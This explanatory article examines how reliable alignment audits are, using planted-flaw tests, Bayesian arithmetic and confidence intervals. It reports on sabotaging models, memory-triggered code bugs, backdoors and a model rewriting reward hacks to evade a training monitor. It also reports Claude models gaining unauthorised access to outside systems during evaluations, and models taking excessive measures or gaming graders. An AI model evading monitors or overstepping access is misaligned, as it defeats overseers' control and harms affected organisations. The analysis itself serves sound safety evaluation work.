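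Model diffing has had some success with unplanned differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested a method based on sparse autoencoders and a simpler one based on a language model. Both found undocumented differences between a preview version of Google's Gemini and the stable release. But both missed the planted behaviour in a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. They instead found that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the fine-tuning.

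The natural differences seem to have been easier to find in this case. But the two tasks had different standards, because any real difference counted as a discovery with Gemini and only one did with Gemma. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which looks for features that one model has and a separately built model lacks, describes its method as a first step that needs rigorous validation.

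A fairer comparison would use a natural and a planted version of the same behaviour at the same strength. The sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced in OLMo 3 7B would be a good candidate because nobody planted it and its source in the preference data is known. Researchers could take the model from before preference training, train it on sycophantic transcripts until it gives in as often as the naturally sycophantic model, and run the same tools on both.

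## What does a test result tell an alignment audit?

When an alignment audit finds nothing, either the model has no hidden flaw or the auditors missed one. Tests on planted behaviours help auditors weigh these two possibilities by estimating how often the audit detects a flaw that is present (its sensitivity) and how often it reports one that is absent (its false alarm rate). Auditors need both rates to judge how reassuring a clean result is.

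### The arithmetic of a clean audit

Suppose auditors believe, before they start, that a new model has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. They would then expect 50 of 1,000 such models to be flawed. The table shows the expected results if the audit wrongly flags 10% of clean models and catches either 90% or 30% of flawed ones.

| | 90% sensitivity | 30% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models flagged | 45 | 15 |
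| Flawed models missed | 5 | 35 |
| Clean models flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Clean models passed | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean audit | 5/860 = 0.6% | 35/890 = 3.9% |
| Chance of a flaw after an alarm | 45/140 = 32% | 15/110 = 14% |

If an audit has 90% sensitivity, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 5% to 0.6%. At 30% sensitivity, a clean result lowers it only to 3.9%, so the developer learns very little. Even at 90% sensitivity, about two in three alarms are false, so an alarm is a reason to investigate further.

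The same calculation is shorter in terms of odds. If s is the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, then

odds of a flaw after a clean audit = odds before × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

The fraction is 1/9 in the first case and 7/9 in the second, whatever the starting odds. If s and f are equal, the fraction is 1 and the audit provides no evidence. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 99% makes a clean result ten times as strong, but lowering the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% hardly affects it. The false alarm rate matters much more when the audit raises an alarm.

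Sensitivity can vary this much between groups of models. In AuditBench, the best tool was nearly three times as successful on models trained on documents as on those trained on transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, so we can't complete the calculation for their agent.

Repeating an audit helps less than the formula implies. Two independent clean audits with 90% sensitivity would divide the odds by 81. But if the first audit missed a flaw because none of its prompts triggered it, a second audit with similar prompts will probably miss it too.

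### Ten planted flaws are too few

An audit that finds nine of ten planted flaws has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 99.7%. An audit would find nine or more of the ten flaws only 2.5% of the time if its true sensitivity were 55%, and nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 99.7%. In the example above, an audit that found no flaw would leave a 2.5% chance that one exists if its sensitivity were 55%, and a chance of less than 0.02% if it were 99.7%.

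Planting more flaws narrows the confidence interval for sensitivity. If auditors find 90 of 100 planted flaws, the interval is 82% to 95%. To be 95% confident that the sensitivity is at least 90%, they would need to find 29 planted flaws without missing any.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same model is no substitute for testing it on more behaviours. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools, but these cover only 14 behaviours. The repeats show how much the agent's results on a given model vary by chance, but they are little help in predicting how it would do on other behaviours. The confidence interval also assumes that the planted flaws are a random sample of the flaws real models might have, and nobody can draw such a sample.

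### Planted flaws in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic uses tests with planted flaws to support its risk assessments. Its February 2026 *Risk Report*, which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, describes tests of its audit methods on deliberately misaligned models. It concludes that the methods catch at least the large majority of the concerning behaviours studied, at least in the weaker models tested. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated as above.

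| Flawed models | Found | Interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with quirks | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 variants with subtle misalignment | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |

The 2025 auditing game is the only one of these exercises in which the researchers worked hard to hide the flaw.

In the first row, the researchers produced the ten quirks with instructions in the system prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged, so this was not a test of corrupted data. One of the three misses, in which the model quietly underperformed on research tasks, is relevant to the risks in the report. An auditor could mistake that underperformance for ordinary weakness.

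The test in the second row is more realistic because the researchers used variants of Anthropic's real training process. The automated audit rated all four models as less aligned than their matching baselines. A short manual review then found highly concerning deception in all four models and, to a lesser degree, concerning behaviour in all four baselines. Anthropic attributes the baselines' behaviour to the way it trained them. An auditor who flagged any model with concerning behaviour would therefore have flagged every baseline too. The test shows that auditors could rank the models correctly, but not how much concerning behaviour should lead them to flag a new model that has no matching baseline.

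The saboteur test produced no false alarms, but with only two benign models, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate reaches 84%.

Two months later, the audit failed to find the problem in a harder test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that researchers trained to insert bugs into code only after it had worked through several separate sessions with the same external memory file. They chose this strategy because it would be difficult for an audit to detect, though they didn't train the model to avoid mentioning it.

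Anthropic's other safeguards did better. Its monitoring of model use detected the harmful behaviour, and its monitoring of training detected the data that caused it. This is a good argument for having several safeguards. But the chance that they all miss a flaw equals the product of their miss rates only if they fail independently, and testing with one planted flaw isn't enough to tell whether they do.

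Anthropic also tested the training monitor by running it on data known to cause emergent misalignment and on a range of realistic reward hacks. The monitor reliably detected all the emergent misalignment data and about 90% of the hacks. The hacks it missed included cases where the model did only the graded part of a task, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

The researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor had reliably detected. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, Mythos Preview brought about 40% of them below it. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't train models against the monitor, but the monitor's sensitivity on the same hacks still fell from 100% to about 60% when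 a capable model tried hard to hide them.

Experiments with planted flaws can also inform the starting probability of subtle misalignment. In February, Anthropic argued that such misalignment is unlikely to arise by accident because its researchers found it hard to produce on purpose. Small changes to the normal training process didn't readily produce a model with a consistent hidden goal, and the model in the 2025 game readily revealed its objective until it had intensive further training. This is reasonable evidence about training processes close to those the researchers tried, but it is weaker for more capable models, as Anthropic acknowledges.

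### What has to carry over

The formula requires the audit's sensitivity to flaws that the model might really have. The tests measure its sensitivity to flaws that researchers chose to plant, so using the test result in the formula assumes that real flaws resemble planted ones in kind, strength and origin.

The bugs that depended on a memory file show why the kind of flaw matters. An audit could detect most behaviours that appear within a single conversation but almost none that need several sessions. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them is also hard to detect. Anthropic tries to expose such models by suppressing the internal signals they use to recognise a test, but the April update reports no direct evidence that this would work reliably. Researchers could look for that evidence by planting a behaviour that stops whenever the model detects signs of a test.

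Strength can matter because rare behaviours may not occur during an audit. The blind audit of saboteurs used about 2,100 conversations per model. If a behaviour appears independently in one conversation in 1,000, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999²¹⁰⁰, or 88%. If it appears in one in 10,000, the chance is 19%. These are upper limits on the sensitivity of such an audit, because the auditor still has to notice the behaviour. A good investigator can raise the rate by choosing situations that provoke the behaviour, but needs some idea of what the behaviour is to choose them.

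The effect of origin is harder to calculate. Anthropic lists five ways in which misalignment might arise:

- The training data directly rewards the behaviour.
- The data rewards one kind of bad behaviour, and the model generalises to others.
- The model learns the behaviour in its initial training on large amounts of text, and later training doesn't remove it.
- Unbalanced data teaches the behaviour even though each example looks harmless.
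- The model hides its misalignment by deliberately producing good-looking answers during training.

Transcripts that demonstrate a behaviour imitate the first route. The sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B came from something like the fourth route, and AuditBench has no models whose behaviour arose that way. Szablewski and colleagues planted the same quirks in several ways and found that a behaviour's origin can make a large difference even when the behaviours are equally strong.

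An auditor who is unsure whether a test result carries over to real flaws can include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose the sensitivity to real flaws is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. The average is 60%, so a clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw from 5% to 2.3%. The remaining probability is about four times as high as it would be if the sensitivity were known to be 90%.

### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

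*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the structure of the data.

Two identical collections of animal photographs could each include 200 dogs wearing red collars. In one, an attacker added the collars so that a network would classify any animal with a red collar as a dog. In the other, the dogs happened to be wearing them. Networks trained in the same way on the two collections will be identical, and both may learn to treat a red collar as a sign of a dog. A detector that examines only the data and the network must produce the same result in both cases, so it will either miss the attack or raise a false alarm about an innocent feature.

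A detector therefore has to assume something about how backdoors differ from natural features. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, which fails if those examples resemble clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Roughly, this means that adding a training example with the trigger would change the model's predictions more than adding one with any other equally common feature. Their detection method has theoretical guarantees under this assumption, but the guarantees don't cover an attacker who chooses a weaker trigger or a data set with a stronger natural feature.

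Tests with planted backdoors can hide this dependence. Researchers usually want a trigger that works reliably, so they tend to plant strong ones. A detector that looks for strong features will then do well, but the test won't show how well the detector detects weak features.

The argument is less of a problem for an auditor who can judge the behaviour itself. A model that sabotages its users' code is unacceptable whether an attacker, a faulty reward or a quirk of the data caused the sabotage. But the auditor has to see the behaviour first, and it may appear only when a hidden trigger is present. In theory, there can also be backdoors that no practical test can detect.

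### Useful for rejecting tools, risky for approving models

The tests are still useful despite these limits. If planted flaws are generally easier to find than natural ones, a tool's measured sensitivity is an upper bound on its sensitivity to natural flaws. If a tool misses a strong, simple planted flaw that passed its manipulation check, it will probably miss subtler flaws of the same kind, and auditors can rule it out for finding those. But one miss doesn't justify rejecting a tool for every purpose, since AuditBench's tools differed in which behaviours they exposed.

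A high score can give false confidence. A 90% detection rate depends on the audit and on the set of flaws planted to test it, and the developer often chooses both. Even well-intentioned researchers may tune their tools on the planted flaws they have, or stop adding difficult ones once the results look good. Readers may then trust the audit more than if the developer had published no figure, even though it is no more sensitive to real flaws.

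Anthropic's audits have already missed some flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added evaluations aimed at this behaviour, including an impossible hacking task.

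The April update reports a similar gap. Staff discovered the most concerning behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview, such as taking excessive measures to finish a difficult task, while using the model for complex work, not through the evaluation suite. These cases don't give a sensitivity figure, because nobody knows how many natural flaws there were to find, but they show that an audit can detect planted flaws and still miss serious natural ones.

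Known natural flaws can also help with calibration. After discovering the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding four out of four is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 40%, and the researchers already knew about the incidents when they designed the search. But nobody had to invent the test cases, so there was less doubt that they were realistic.

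### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to think its models have no severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Three concern experience with earlier models, attempts to produce misaligned ones, and the training process. In the terms used above, these set the starting probability. The fourth is the audit itself, the alignment assessment, which should lower that probability further. The report separately covers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and lists among its limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

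METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed this kind of argument several times. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought several supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again thought the risk was probably low. They relied mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

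The reviewers doubted that the methods were sensitive enough. If they are right, Anthropic's conclusion about risk may still be correct, but a clean audit adds little support for it. That would become a serious problem as models grow more capable, because the argument from limited capabilities would weaken and the conclusion would have to depend more on the audit.

The October review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

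Calibration can also go out of date. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work with more immediate safety uses, partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A black-box audit that caught 90% of planted flaws in an older model might catch fewer in these. White-box tools might catch the flaws it misses, but they need calibration too. In February, Anthropic said that it had not fully repeated its planted-flaw tests with its newest auditing tools, or with new test models built from its most capable ones, which it considers the most likely to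 evade detection.
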